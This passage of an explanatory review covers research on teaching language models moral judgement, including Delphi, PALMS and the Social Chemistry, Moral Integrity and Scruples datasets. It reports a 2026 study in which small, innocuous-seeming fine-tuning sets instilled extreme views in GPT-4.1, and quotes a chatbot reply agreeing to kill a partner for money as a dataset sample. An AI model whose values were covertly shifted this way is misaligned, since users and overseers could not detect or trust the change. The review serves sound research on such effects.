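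The comparison used 100 story openings and tested Delphi against three other ways of choosing sentences. One replaced Delphi with a classifier that favours cheerful text. The other two were standard methods, beam search and greedy decoding, which select text only for its probability. Three people rated each story.

| Quality rated | Delphi | Sentiment classifier | Beam search | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
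| Care | 51.3 | 39.3 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| Fairness | 36.3 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 28.7 |
| Loyalty | 36.7 | 32.0 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| Sanctity | 43.7 | 39.0 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Effect on characters | 64.2 | 51.0 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| Language quality | 63.6 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 55.0 |

Delphi's stories scored 4.7 to 13.2 points higher than the best alternative on the five moral measures, a relative gain of 12.1% to 30.5%. Language quality was about the same as with the sentiment classifier and beam search. But some of the improvement has little to do with morality. In one beam-search story, a darts player loses all his matches and gives up the game, while in Delphi's version he wins the tournament. Losing at darts isn't immoral, but the raters' instructions listed winning a prize as a positive effect on a character.

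The third test used ETHICS again, with each model trained on 100 examples from each of its five parts. The table gives the percentage correct on the ordinary test, then on the hard test.

| Part | Delphi | UNICORN | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 55.6 / 43.3 | 47.6 / 36.3 | 33.9 / 21.1 |
| Duties | 49.6 / 31.0 | 24.7 / 17.5 | 16.9 / 11.0 |
| Virtues | 29.5 / 18.2 | 20.1 / 14.2 | 1.6 / 0.8 |
| Well-being | 84.9 / 76.0 | 80.3 / 70.2 | 82.8 / 70.4 |
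| Commonsense | 81.0 / 69.0 | 72.8 / 57.9 | 69.9 / 55.4 |

Delphi led on every part. On the ordinary test, its relative gain over the best baseline ranged from 2.5% on well-being to 100.9% on duties. The gain on duties would look smaller if statements were scored individually instead of in groups. If errors were independent, Delphi's group score of 49.6% and the baseline's 24.7% would correspond to getting about 84% and 70% of single statements right.

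The commonsense result is weak evidence of transfer because the Norm Bank already contained the short scenarios from that part of ETHICS. The other four parts were new to Delphi, so its gains there are more convincing. UNICORN's commonsense training also helped, raising the ordinary justice score from 33.9% to 47.6% before any moral training.

### Abilities left untested

Hate-speech detection, choosing kinder sentences and applying moral frameworks are all closely related to the moral judgements in the Norm Bank, which was used to train Delphi. Gains on these tasks show that moral training can help with related tasks, but not how it affects unrelated abilities. Jiang and colleagues report no test of Delphi's arithmetic, factual knowledge or general writing.

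The language ratings in the story experiment show that Delphi's choices didn't make GPT-2's prose worse, but they don't measure whether Delphi itself could still write. GPT-2 wrote every sentence, and its weights stayed the same while Delphi chose between GPT-2's proposals.

There are reasons to expect that Delphi lost some general performance. It trained for hundreds of thousands of updates on very short answers, and about 1,000 phrases cover 98% of the verdicts in the Norm Bank. If the findings of *A Deafening Silence* carry over, such a narrow vocabulary makes forgetting more likely. However, Delphi came within 0.6 points of UNICORN on DynaHate's first round, so it could still process ordinary posts and learn a new task from 100 examples.

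Jiang and colleagues do not report Delphi's results on UNICORN's six commonsense benchmarks, on which UNICORN had performed strongly. Running them again on Delphi would have been easy, and would have directly measured how much the moral training had reduced performance.

Other researchers have used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in text-based games and to make dialogue systems safer. For some uses, any loss of general ability in Delphi wouldn't matter, because Delphi only scores a second model's candidate outputs, as in the story experiment, and the second model keeps all its abilities. This takes more computing time, since an 11-billion-weight model has to score every candidate.

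### The human rights probe

A model trained on crowd judgements can learn the crowd's prejudices. To test Delphi for this, Jiang and colleagues wrote 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and combined each with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 claims such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right and counted each disagreement by Delphi as bias, although some could be misreadings.

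Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the claims, or about 105 of them. The error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, 2.96% for people from particular continents, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall rate to 0.2%. Many of the original errors may therefore reflect how the world treats these groups, since "have the right" can mean the rights people have in practice.

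The team then tried to repair the model with more data. They took 78,131 queries from the public demo, many of them about gender, race or other identities, and asked crowd workers to correct Delphi's answers. This produced 200,000 new examples, which they added to the Norm Bank to train an improved model, Delphi+.

| Claims tested | Delphi, error rate | Delphi+, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, "have the right" | 1.30% | 0.68% |
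| All groups, "should have the right" | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Wealth and class, "have the right" | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Religion, "have the right" | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The repair roughly halved the errors on the first wording and barely affected accuracy on the Norm Bank, where the two-way free-form score fell from 93.5% to 93.4%. It didn't help every group, and errors for religion rose slightly.

The probe covers only one of the ways Delphi failed. Delphi's output for eating with the left hand in India was "it's normal", although many people there consider it offensive. In other outputs, practising the drums was okay at 12:15 pm but rude at 12:30, and performing genocide was wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" was okay.

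For errors like the last one, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system that checks Delphi's verdicts against one another and against rules. It rewords the event, splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part. It then adds verdicts from ten rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Where verdicts contradict each other, the system decides which to keep by maximising

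Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if verdict i is kept and 0 if it is dropped, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if at least one of the two verdicts is dropped. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its rewordings have a weight of 3, and those from parts and rules have a weight of 1.

Suppose Delphi judges an event "okay" but four verdicts, drawn from the event's parts and from rules, contradict it. Keeping "okay" and dropping the other four scores 3 + 4 = 7, while dropping "okay" and keeping the four scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the hybrid drops "okay". A majority vote among the remaining verdicts then decides the answer. The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7% on difficult queries from the demo but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

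### Averaged opinions and accountability

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) responded to the first Delphi paper by calling models of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy". Better data and added rules don't answer the objection that nobody should build such a system at all.

Talat and colleagues mainly criticise the averaging of moral judgements. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can be very accurate, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox, but moral questions have no such check. They point out that hostility towards Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, so a model trained on judgements collected there could inherit it. Attitudes to slavery and homosexuality changed because people argued against the accepted view. A model that returns the accepted view as its verdict can't contribute to that kind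 of argument, and its users have no way to challenge the verdict.

The second concern is that no person or organisation takes responsibility for Delphi's judgements. A crowd worker who labels an action as wrong can answer for that label, but Delphi combines many workers' labels into judgements on situations that none of them considered. If a company built such a model into an automated system, someone harmed by one of the system's decisions might be unable to find the moral judgement behind it or anyone to defend that judgement.

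Talat and colleagues also question whether the data are about morality. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is more health advice than a moral judgement. Short descriptions can also be ambiguous. The phrase "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", from one of Delphi's published comparisons, could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has a cheeseburger.

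In a revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes moral judgements and doesn't prescribe them. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They say nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority or a source of advice. They also reject the claim that conflicting judgements are a poor starting point, since moral philosophers often start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They take no side on whether moral truths exist, but suggest that if they do, the average of many judgements might converge on them, as the average of many guesses can converge on the number of marbles in a jar.

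The comparison with a survey is fair for the Norm Bank but less so for Delphi. A survey reports how many people hold each view, while Delphi gives a single verdict that hides any disagreement. Jiang and colleagues call "people think abandoning babies is bad" descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" prescriptive, and Delphi's answers take the second form. Its uses are also prescriptive, because a system that uses Delphi's scores to pick story sentences or steer a game agent treats the crowd's average as the standard to meet.

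In their reply, Jiang and colleagues address responsibility less fully. They say that humans should decide whether, when and how to apply a model like Delphi. That makes whoever deploys it answerable for the results, but that person would struggle to explain a verdict that comes from 11 billion weights. The hybrid system helps a little, because its users can trace which rules and partial verdicts decided the outcome.

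## PALMS: changing GPT-3 with eighty written answers

PALMS is a method for changing how a language model answers sensitive questions by fine-tuning it on a few dozen carefully written answers. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), then at OpenAI, tried it on eight sizes of GPT-3. They trained the models on 80 answers by a professional writer, who followed positions the researchers had set beforehand, whereas Delphi learned from 1.7 million examples built from crowd judgements. Unlike the ETHICS and Delphi researchers, Solaiman and Dennison also tested unrelated abilities before and after training, and most of the scores moved by less than one point.

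### The seven steps

Solaiman and Dennison first listed subjects they considered sensitive and grouped them under eight headings: abuse and violence, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice, politics, relationships, sexual activity, and terrorism. They then wrote a position for each heading. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty or likeability and treat goodness, attractiveness and likeability as subjective.

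The third step was to write 80 prompts, all of them questions. Only ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted subjects on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered history, science, technology and government policy. One was about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

In the fourth step, the hired writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words. For the ten sensitive questions, the researchers outlined what each answer should convey. They checked the other 70 answers and edited them where necessary. The answer about beauty explains that standards of attractiveness differ between people, cultures and generations, and that some people look mainly at the face while others care more about personality or body shape. The answers had to be written in the style of an encyclopaedia, with no first person, anecdotes or contractions.

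The quality of the written answers affected the quality of the model's output. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the model's output was as weak as her examples. Those answers also seemed to make the model more biased, though the two researchers didn't investigate why.

The fifth step is fine-tuning, the sixth is evaluation, and the seventh is to repeat any step where the evaluation shows a weakness. Solaiman and Dennison completed one round of revision using a validation set of questions, and kept 40 separate questions for the final test.

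### Forty updates

The largest model, with 175 billion weights, went through the answers twice in batches of four:

80 answers × 2 passes ÷ 4 answers per update = 40 updates

Delphi's training ran for 10,000 times as many updates. The learning rate was also low, at 0.000002, or one-thirtieth of the default. The smallest model, with 125 million weights, used batches of eight and so had only 20 updates, but its learning rate was ten times higher. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the public announcement of the work, lists the size of the 80 answers as about 120 kilobytes and that of GPT-3's pretraining data as 570 gigabytes, roughly 4.75 million times as much.

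Eighty answers can't have taught GPT-3 much about abuse, medicine or elections. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model was extrapolating from similar passages in its pretraining data, and 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among the training questions. This fits the evidence from ETHICS and Delphi that most of the relevant knowledge comes from pretraining.

The researchers chose the size of the dataset after small experiments on the largest model. Improvements in punctuation, relevance and answer length mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. These are measures of style, so they don't show how many examples a model needs to learn a moral position.

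### The control model and the change in behaviour

A model might become less offensive simply because it trained on well-edited prose. To check, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned a control copy of each model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They matched the passages in length to the written answers and chose them without regard to moral or political stance. One passage defines biblical apocrypha, and another reports a rise in interest rates.

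Each model then answered the 40 test questions three times. An automatic tool, the Perspective API, estimated how likely a reader would be to find each answer toxic. Three human raters, who didn't know which model had produced each answer, scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the written position.

PALMS training lowered toxicity across model sizes. The original models tended to become more toxic as they got larger, and the gap was most notable at 175 billion weights, where the original GPT-3 scored worst and the PALMS version best. The control models fell in between, so good prose explains part of the improvement, but less of it than the chosen answers do.

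Human ratings also rose at every size, and PALMS had more effect on larger models. For the largest model, the average over the eight categories rose from 2.88 to 3.92. The biggest gain was on human characteristics, from 2.55 to 4.35, and the smallest was on terrorism, from 3.26 to 3.47. Each category score is based on only 15 answers to five questions. The human characteristics category also had test questions close to the training material, since the training set asked what makes a person beautiful and the test asked who the most beautiful person is.

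An answer could be rated higher and still be bad. In one test question, a child described sexual abuse by a teacher. The original model answered that the child should not question the teacher. After PALMS training, the model identified the behaviour as grooming and suggested telling the police or another adult, but it added that the child should be "very grateful" to have a choice. Solaiman and Dennison call that remark actively harmful.

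Another weakness of the control is that it consisted of prose passages, while the PALMS data consisted of questions with answers. The control models therefore weren't fine-tuned to answer questions, and the raters may have preferred the PALMS models partly because their answers stayed on topic. A model fine-tuned on only the 70 general questions would help separate this effect from that of the sensitive answers, but Solaiman and Dennison report no results for such a model.

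### Eighteen tests of general ability

Solaiman and Dennison ran 18 tests on the largest model before and after PALMS training. Thirteen are arithmetic. In the other five, the model supplies the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), answers trivia questions (Quizbowl), unscrambles words, chooses the best ending for a story or set of instructions (HellaSwag), and solves analogies from an American college entrance exam (SAT). The table gives scores in per cent and changes in percentage points.

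| Test | Original GPT-3 | After PALMS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 2 digits | 99.94 | 99.94 | 0.00 |
| Addition, 3 digits | 94.84 | 94.24 | −0.60 |
| Addition, 4 digits | 90.79 | 89.50 | −1.29 |
| Addition, 5 digits | 90.45 | 88.70 | −1.75 |
| Addition, 6 digits | 78.64 | 76.55 | −2.09 |
| Subtraction, 2 digits | 98.10 | 98.25 | +0.15 |
| Subtraction, 3 digits | 94.45 | 94.15 | −0.30 |
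| Subtraction, 4 digits | 89.89 | 89.85 | −0.04 |
| Subtraction, 5 digits | 82.40 | 84.10 | +1.70 |
| Subtraction, 6 digits | 73.94 | 73.60 | −0.34 |
| Multiplication, 2 digits | 26.24 | 25.04 | −1.20 |
| Mixed operations, 1 digit | 22.10 | 20.64 | −1.46 |
| Sum of a number's digits | 7.54 | 7.80 | +0.26 |
| LAMBADA | 84.25 | 83.50 | −0.75 |
| Quizbowl | 72.90 | 74.30 | +1.40 |
| Anagrams | 41.40 | 40.80 | −0.60 |
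| HellaSwag | 79.20 | 79.50 | +0.30 |
| SAT analogies | 64.40 | 64.70 | +0.30 |

The mean change is −0.35 points, with 11 scores down, six up and one unchanged. The net loss comes entirely from the 13 arithmetic tests, which fell by 0.54 points on average, while the other five tests rose by an average of 0.13. On the addition tests, the loss grows steadily with the number of digits, which looks like a small but real effect. The subtraction tests show no such pattern.

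Some of these changes are probably noise. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used 2,000 problems for each arithmetic test and 374 analogies. With tests of that size, the fall in six-digit addition would be about 42 more wrong answers, and the gain on analogies would be one more right answer. Solaiman and Dennison used updated versions of the tests, which may have different numbers of problems, and they give no margins of error. The 80 answers are unlikely to have taught the model five-digit subtraction, so the 1.7-point gain there shows roughly how much a score can change by chance.

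The format of a test can affect its scores far more than the moral training did. In the 2020 paper, GPT-3 solved 9 to 10% of five-digit addition problems. The same kind of model scores 90% in the PALMS table, where the numbers are written with commas, which are known to improve GPT-3's arithmetic.

Solaiman and Dennison's summary of the results doesn't quite match the full figures. It lists 12 tests as within one point of the original, including five-digit subtraction and mixed operations, which moved by 1.70 and 1.46. It puts anagrams in the next band up, although that score moved by only 0.60, and it lists two-digit addition as a loss, although its two scores are identical. In the full figures, 11 tests moved by less than one point, six by between one and two, and one by slightly more than two. The claim that most scores stayed within 1% is still correct.

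A larger gap in the evidence is that Solaiman and Dennison ran these tests only on the 175-billion-weight model. They reasoned that a loss would be easiest to see in the most capable model. But they trained the smaller models at higher learning rates, and those models gained less from the training, so the trade-off could be worse for them.

The control model is also missing from the table, so we can't tell from the results whether the moral content caused the small loss. Solaiman and Dennison think fine-tuning itself may be responsible. They report, without giving figures, that they had seen models fine-tuned for classification "severely lose capability integrity". That observation is directly relevant to ETHICS and Delphi, whose models trained for much longer on labels and short verdicts.

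PALMS differs from that kind of training in several ways that should limit forgetting. Its updates were few and very small, its answers were full paragraphs with a wide vocabulary, and seven in eight of its questions were about ordinary subjects. Because the experiment changed all of these together, it can't show which protected the model.

### Changes the tests could miss

The 18 tests call for short answers that a program can mark, and none covers programming, long writing or languages other than English. Solaiman and Dennison also compared the two models by hand on translation, summaries, poetry and the formatting of phone numbers. The PALMS model translated "I love you" into Bangla correctly, while the original model produced nonsense. However, the researchers picked each example from ten outputs, so the comparison shows only that the PALMS model could still attempt these tasks.

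They also found changes in word associations. They gave each model openings such as "Muslims are", collected 800 continuations for each, and recorded the most common descriptive word. In the largest model, the top word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood", which they read as a reference to Islamism, to "Heterosexual", which they describe as a different bias. For men it changed from "Hero" to "Computer". Two of the smaller models got worse. In the one with 760 million weights, the word for Muslims went from "Numberless" to "Isil", and in the one with 125 million it went from "Brotherhood" to "Terrorism". A single top word is a crude measure, but it shows changes in how a model describes people that no arithmetic test would detect.

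Later work found much larger hidden changes. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers, most of them factually defensible. One set consisted of answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose with a right-wing slant. Training on it left accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, within one point of the original. But 28% of the model's answers to open questions, such as what it thought about a particular ethnic group, contained extreme views, compared with none before training. After training on 100 conversations about music that suggested the listener was a conservative who liked country music, the figure was 51%.

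These results show that a stable mathematics score is poor evidence that a small dataset changed only what its makers intended. They don't show that PALMS had similar effects, because these models trained for longer than GPT-3 did under PALMS. The models went through 200 answers four times, one answer at a time, which makes 800 updates. Graham and colleagues also found weaker shifts when the same economics answers had the tone of an ordinary assistant.

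Solaiman and Dennison left open whether putting the answers in the prompt would work as well as fine-tuning. In the experiments, five training examples in GPT-4.1's prompt moved its views in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but less far.

### Who writes the positions

PALMS makes the choice of values explicit, since somebody has to write the positions before training. Solaiman and Dennison based theirs on US and international human rights law, which they say was the viewpoint they felt able to model. Many of their reasons for these positions are legal. For instance, the model shouldn't diagnose illness, partly because practising medicine requires a licence. OpenAI also lists Western movements for equality, such as the US civil rights movement, as a source.

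The law leaves many questions undecided, as Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge in their notes on injustice, where they write that "lack of a position is still a position". Their own position on human characteristics, for example, treats goodness as subjective. Many philosophers and religious believers think that view is false, so it is not neutral, though it may sound neutral.

The raters judged only how well each answer fitted the positions, so their ratings don't show whether the positions are right. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of value conflicts in GPT-3, supports small targeted datasets but argues that the values and experience of everyone involved matter, including the engineers, the writers and the people who rate the output. It also warns that toxicity scores may work poorly when values conflict.

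The method doesn't favour good positions over bad ones. Solaiman and Dennison admit that GPT-3's pretraining text is so varied that developers could, in theory, use PALMS to train in almost any position. They didn't test this by training on opposite values, but Graham and colleagues later ran a similar test. Training GPT-4.1 on left-leaning answers to the same economics questions moved it about as far left as training on right-leaning answers had moved it right.

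In a later version of the paper, Solaiman and Dennison add that the method may not reproduce cultures well if they rarely appear in the pretraining data. If so, developers would need more examples to teach a model the customs of a small community that has published little in English than to teach it an American view that is common online.

In 2021, OpenAI left the choice of values to its customers, within the limits of its charter. PALMS grew out of work for a customer who wanted a respectful model. By 2026, several AI companies were consulting religious groups as well as their own staff. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These talks may influence the constitution, the document that sets out the values its model Claude should have. The Philadelphia Inquirer's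 *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports on a meeting in New York between companies including Anthropic and OpenAI and representatives of Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox, Mormon and other groups. The organisers hope for a shared set of principles that companies will follow. Writing these principles would amount to the second step of PALMS, carried out by many more people.

Such a list would be hard to write. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part in the meeting, pointed out that religious communities have different priorities. Fauria (2026) reports in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. This is open to the objection that Talat and colleagues raised against Delphi, and some scholars of religion object on similar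 grounds. The anthropologist Webb Keane told Fauria that treating religion as a source of rules to extract favours the scriptural faiths and distorts those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that mixing traditions will make sense of none of them.

Anthropic says it isn't trying to align Claude with any one tradition and mainly wants to learn how good character forms. A discussion about mentors who act as an external conscience led its researchers to give Claude a tool that returns a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Building the tool into Claude's decision process markedly reduced misaligned behaviour on several internal tests, though the researchers don't yet know how much of the effect comes from simply pausing. This kind of approach avoids some of the trouble with averaging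 because the traditions don't have to agree on a verdict.

Other critics doubt the whole exercise. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press that it was at best a distraction. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that talk of making these systems good assumes that companies should build them. Altman raised a different concern in October 2026, calling it a safety issue when people ascribe "religious force" to AI models or surrender human judgement to them (Berkowitz, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman*).

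Consultation lets a company hear from a wider range of people, but the company still decides whom to invite and what to do with their advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer found it unclear how far the companies act on what they hear. PALMS involved far fewer people but was more open about its positions. It sets out all eight in about two pages, with a reason for each, so a critic can dispute a particular sentence and knows who wrote it. Delphi's users had no such text to dispute. PALMS was not fully open, though, because OpenAI kept the 70 general questions and answers private under its data policy, apart from a couple of sample questions.

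## Training on rules of thumb and disputed cases

Two datasets give models reasons for moral judgements, not just verdicts such as "it's rude". Social Chemistry 101 attaches one-sentence rules of thumb to everyday situations, and the Moral Integrity Corpus attaches them to chatbot replies. A third dataset, Scruples, records how votes divide on cases where people disagree. Fine-tuning on these data has brought uneven gains, and most of the studies tested only moral tasks. The one study that looked for a side effect found that Mistral-7B was worse at predicting ordinary web text after moral training.

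### Situations, replies and rules

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations for *Social Chemistry 101* from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short everyday stories. Crowd workers wrote one to five rules for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. They produced 292,000 rules, which later supplied most of Delphi's training examples.

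*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the format with a narrator who reminds a coworker to pay for crashing into the narrator's car. The rule of thumb is "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs", the moral foundation is fairness, and the judgement is "you should". In the full dataset, workers also estimated how many people would agree with a rule, whether the action was legal, and how much cultural pressure people feel about it.

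Rules for the same situation can conflict. For "punching a friend who stole from me", one rule is that injuring a person is unacceptable and another is that wanting revenge is OK. Forbes and colleagues present the rules as descriptions of norms in English-speaking North America and don't try to reconcile them.

In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to conversation. They put questions from Reddit to three chatbots, filtered the replies for moral content, and had three workers each write a rule for every exchange. The corpus has 38,000 exchanges and 99,000 distinct rules. It adds liberty to the usual five moral foundations.

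In one record, the chatbot is asked whether it would kill the love of its life for $1 million, and it replies that it would, for the money. The worker's rule is "It is wrong to kill your significant other". The worker marked the reply as disagreeing with the rule, rated a violation 5 out of 5 for severity, and guessed that over 99% of people would accept the rule. The record lists harm and betrayal as the moral foundations. The worker also wrote a better reply: "No amount of money could convince me to kill my love."

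Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to write such rules for new exchanges. Raters found its best rules about as relevant on average as human ones (4.02 and 4.03 out of 5), although nearly 28% were irrelevant. The rules from a GPT-2 model trained on Social Chemistry overlapped in wording with the human ones about as little as randomly chosen rules did, yet raters gave them 3.68 for relevance. GPT-2 trained on the corpus itself scored between 3.64 and 4.03, depending on how it selected its words. The model trained on Social Chemistry was therefore writing relevant rules in different words, which a score based on word overlap cannot detect.

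### Six training formats

Liu, Jiang and colleagues relied mainly on scores of that kind. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on 10,000 records, each with a single moral foundation. In two training formats, the models learned to write the rule, either directly or after naming the foundation. In four others, they learned to give the judgement, either directly or after first stating the foundation, the rule, or both. In testing, the models had to produce these intermediate steps themselves.

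The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest sequence of words that the output shares, in order, with the human answer. A perfect match scores 1.

| Model writes | Mistral, Social Chemistry | Mistral, Moral Integrity | Llama-3, Social Chemistry | Llama-3, Moral Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.213 | 0.168 | 0.343 | 0.332 |
| Foundation, then rule | 0.401 | 0.379 | 0.340 | 0.352 |
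| Judgement | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.440 | 0.109 |
| Foundation, then judgement | 0.464 | 0.314 | 0.411 | 0.254 |
| Rule, then judgement | 0.464 | 0.061 | 0.400 | 0.061 |
| Foundation, rule, then judgement | 0.463 | 0.306 | 0.370 | 0.314 |

Naming the moral foundation first at least doubled Mistral's scores for judgements, and nearly doubled or more than doubled its scores for rules. Llama-3 improved on the Moral Integrity Corpus but did slightly worse on Social Chemistry. Writing only the rule before the judgement helped in one of the four cases. *Beyond Labels* (2024) reports that models trained on ethical labels with reasons classified statements more accurately than models trained on labels alone, but Llama-3's results suggest that explanation doesn't always help.

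Part of Mistral's gain may come from learning the expected form of an answer. Mistral had only been pretrained, while Llama-3 was already tuned to follow instructions and started with much higher scores on rules. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it can't separate form from moral content. If the reference is "it's bad", the opposite judgment "it's good" scores higher than "you shouldn't", which agrees with the reference but shares no words with it.

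### The pragmatics argument

Pragmatics is the study of what people convey in context beyond the literal meaning of their words. An exchange in the Moral Integrity Corpus shows why it matters for morality. A user asks a chatbot who its latest romantic interest was, and it replies, "I discovered how much I love my sister." The reply is innocent by itself and disturbing only as an answer to that question.

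Liu, Jiang and colleagues argue that language models are poorly equipped for this because they learn meaning from which words occur together. Two situations can raise the same moral concern but have almost no words in common. In Social Chemistry, for example, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother are both categorized under authority. If a model groups situations by wording, it should handle a new one well only when its training data included something very similar. Liu, Jiang and colleagues call this the "pragmatic dilemma" and consider it the main obstacle to teaching models moral reasoning. Researchers have since made a related argument about gender stereotypes.

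Their first test trained BERT to name the moral foundation of a situation or rule, with sentiment classification as a comparison. On rules, BERT's accuracy approached 100% on training examples but was much lower on new ones. In a simplified two-class version, they increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on new examples didn't improve for Social Chemistry and improved only slightly for the Moral Integrity Corpus, while sentiment accuracy approached 100%.

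Liu, Jiang and colleagues infer from the near-perfect training accuracy that the task isn't too difficult, but a network can also memorise labels that follow no pattern. People don't apply these labels consistently. When Ziems and colleagues measured how well human annotators reproduced the foundation labels, F1 ranged from 31 out of 100 for sanctity to 57 for care. Their fine-tuned ALBERT model beat the humans on all six foundations. Labels this noisy would limit any model's accuracy on new examples, whether or not moral meaning depends on context.

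The second test examined the fine-tuned Mistral and Llama-3 models. For each new situation, the researchers ranked a sample of training situations by how similar the model's internal activations were, giving more weight to situations the model had learned well. They then checked whether the model gave a higher average probability to the answers from the more similar half than to those from the other half. It did for 91% to almost 100% of new situations, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

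Models therefore tend to answer new cases as they learned to answer similar ones. Ren and Sutherland's account of fine-tuning also predicts this for any subject. There is no matching figure for sentiment.

The researchers also checked how many of the ten most helpful training situations shared the new situation's moral foundation. This share mostly stayed the same under the better training formats, which the researchers took as evidence that the dilemma persisted. However, in the sentiment comparison, only half of the helpful examples had the right label, about what chance would give with two labels, even though fine-tuned models classify sentiment very well. A low share therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to learn a concept.

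These tests show that training on moral foundations generalises poorly, but they don't show that pragmatics is the cause. A more direct test would keep a reply fixed and change the question before it, so that only the reply's implication changed.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also measured Mistral's perplexity on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. It rose more after fine-tuning on moral data than on sentiment data, and they attribute the difference to the pragmatic nature of morality. The comparison shows that the size of the increase depends on the training data, but the two datasets also differ in length and style, so the cause remains unclear. The researchers report no tests of arithmetic, general knowledge or other downstream tasks.

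### Keeping the disagreement

ETHICS included Reddit stories only if 95% of voters agreed. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) also kept the disputed ones. It contains 32,766 anecdotes from the same forum, with 626,714 votes taken from the comments. Voters can blame the writer, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In one anecdote, the writer shut the door on a salesperson, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson.

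Scruples also contains 10,000 dilemmas, each a random pair of actions from the anecdotes. At least five crowd workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. For one pair, all five thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

Five votes give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides. Social Chemistry includes 400 rules with 50 annotators each. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) combines these annotations with the annotators' gender, age and income, which the public dataset omits.

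A prediction of 50% for each action in a dilemma could reflect uncertainty about what people think or high confidence that they are evenly split. To distinguish these cases, Lourie and colleagues had the model output two positive numbers, a and b. The expected share of votes for the first action is a / (a + b), and a larger a + b means more confidence in that share. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual votes under a Dirichlet-multinomial distribution with parameters a and b.

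Both a = b = 1 and a = b = 50 predict an even split on average. With a = b = 1, all six possible results of a five-person vote are equally likely, so each has a probability of 17% and a loss of 1.79. With a = b = 50, a 3–2 vote for the first action has a probability of 31% and a loss of 1.18, while a 5–0 vote has a probability of 3.4% and a loss of 3.37. Confidently predicting an even split therefore lowers the loss when people are divided and raises it when they agree.

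The best fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, had a cross-entropy loss of 0.566 on the dilemmas. Always guessing 50:50 would score 0.693, and Lourie and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect knowledge of how opinion divides would score 0.498. RoBERTa therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap. On the anecdotes it scored 1.030, where the best possible score was an estimated 0.742. Always predicting the overall frequency of each verdict would score about 1.13, so RoBERTa had learned much less about what distinguishes one long anecdote from another than it had about the dilemmas.

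### Matching the spread of answers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024), Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues fine-tuned three larger models on Scruples to make each model's probabilities match the proportions of people choosing each answer. They reduced the anecdotes to a choice between right and wrong. The table gives cross-entropy before and after fine-tuning (lower is better).

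| Model | Dilemmas | Anecdotes |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.732 → 0.699 | 0.697 → 0.650 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.670 → 0.665 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.743 → 0.684 | 0.853 → 0.601 |

Before fine-tuning, all three models did worse on the dilemmas than a constant 50:50 guess. Afterward, only Llama-3 beat it, and by less than 0.01. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, had done far better.

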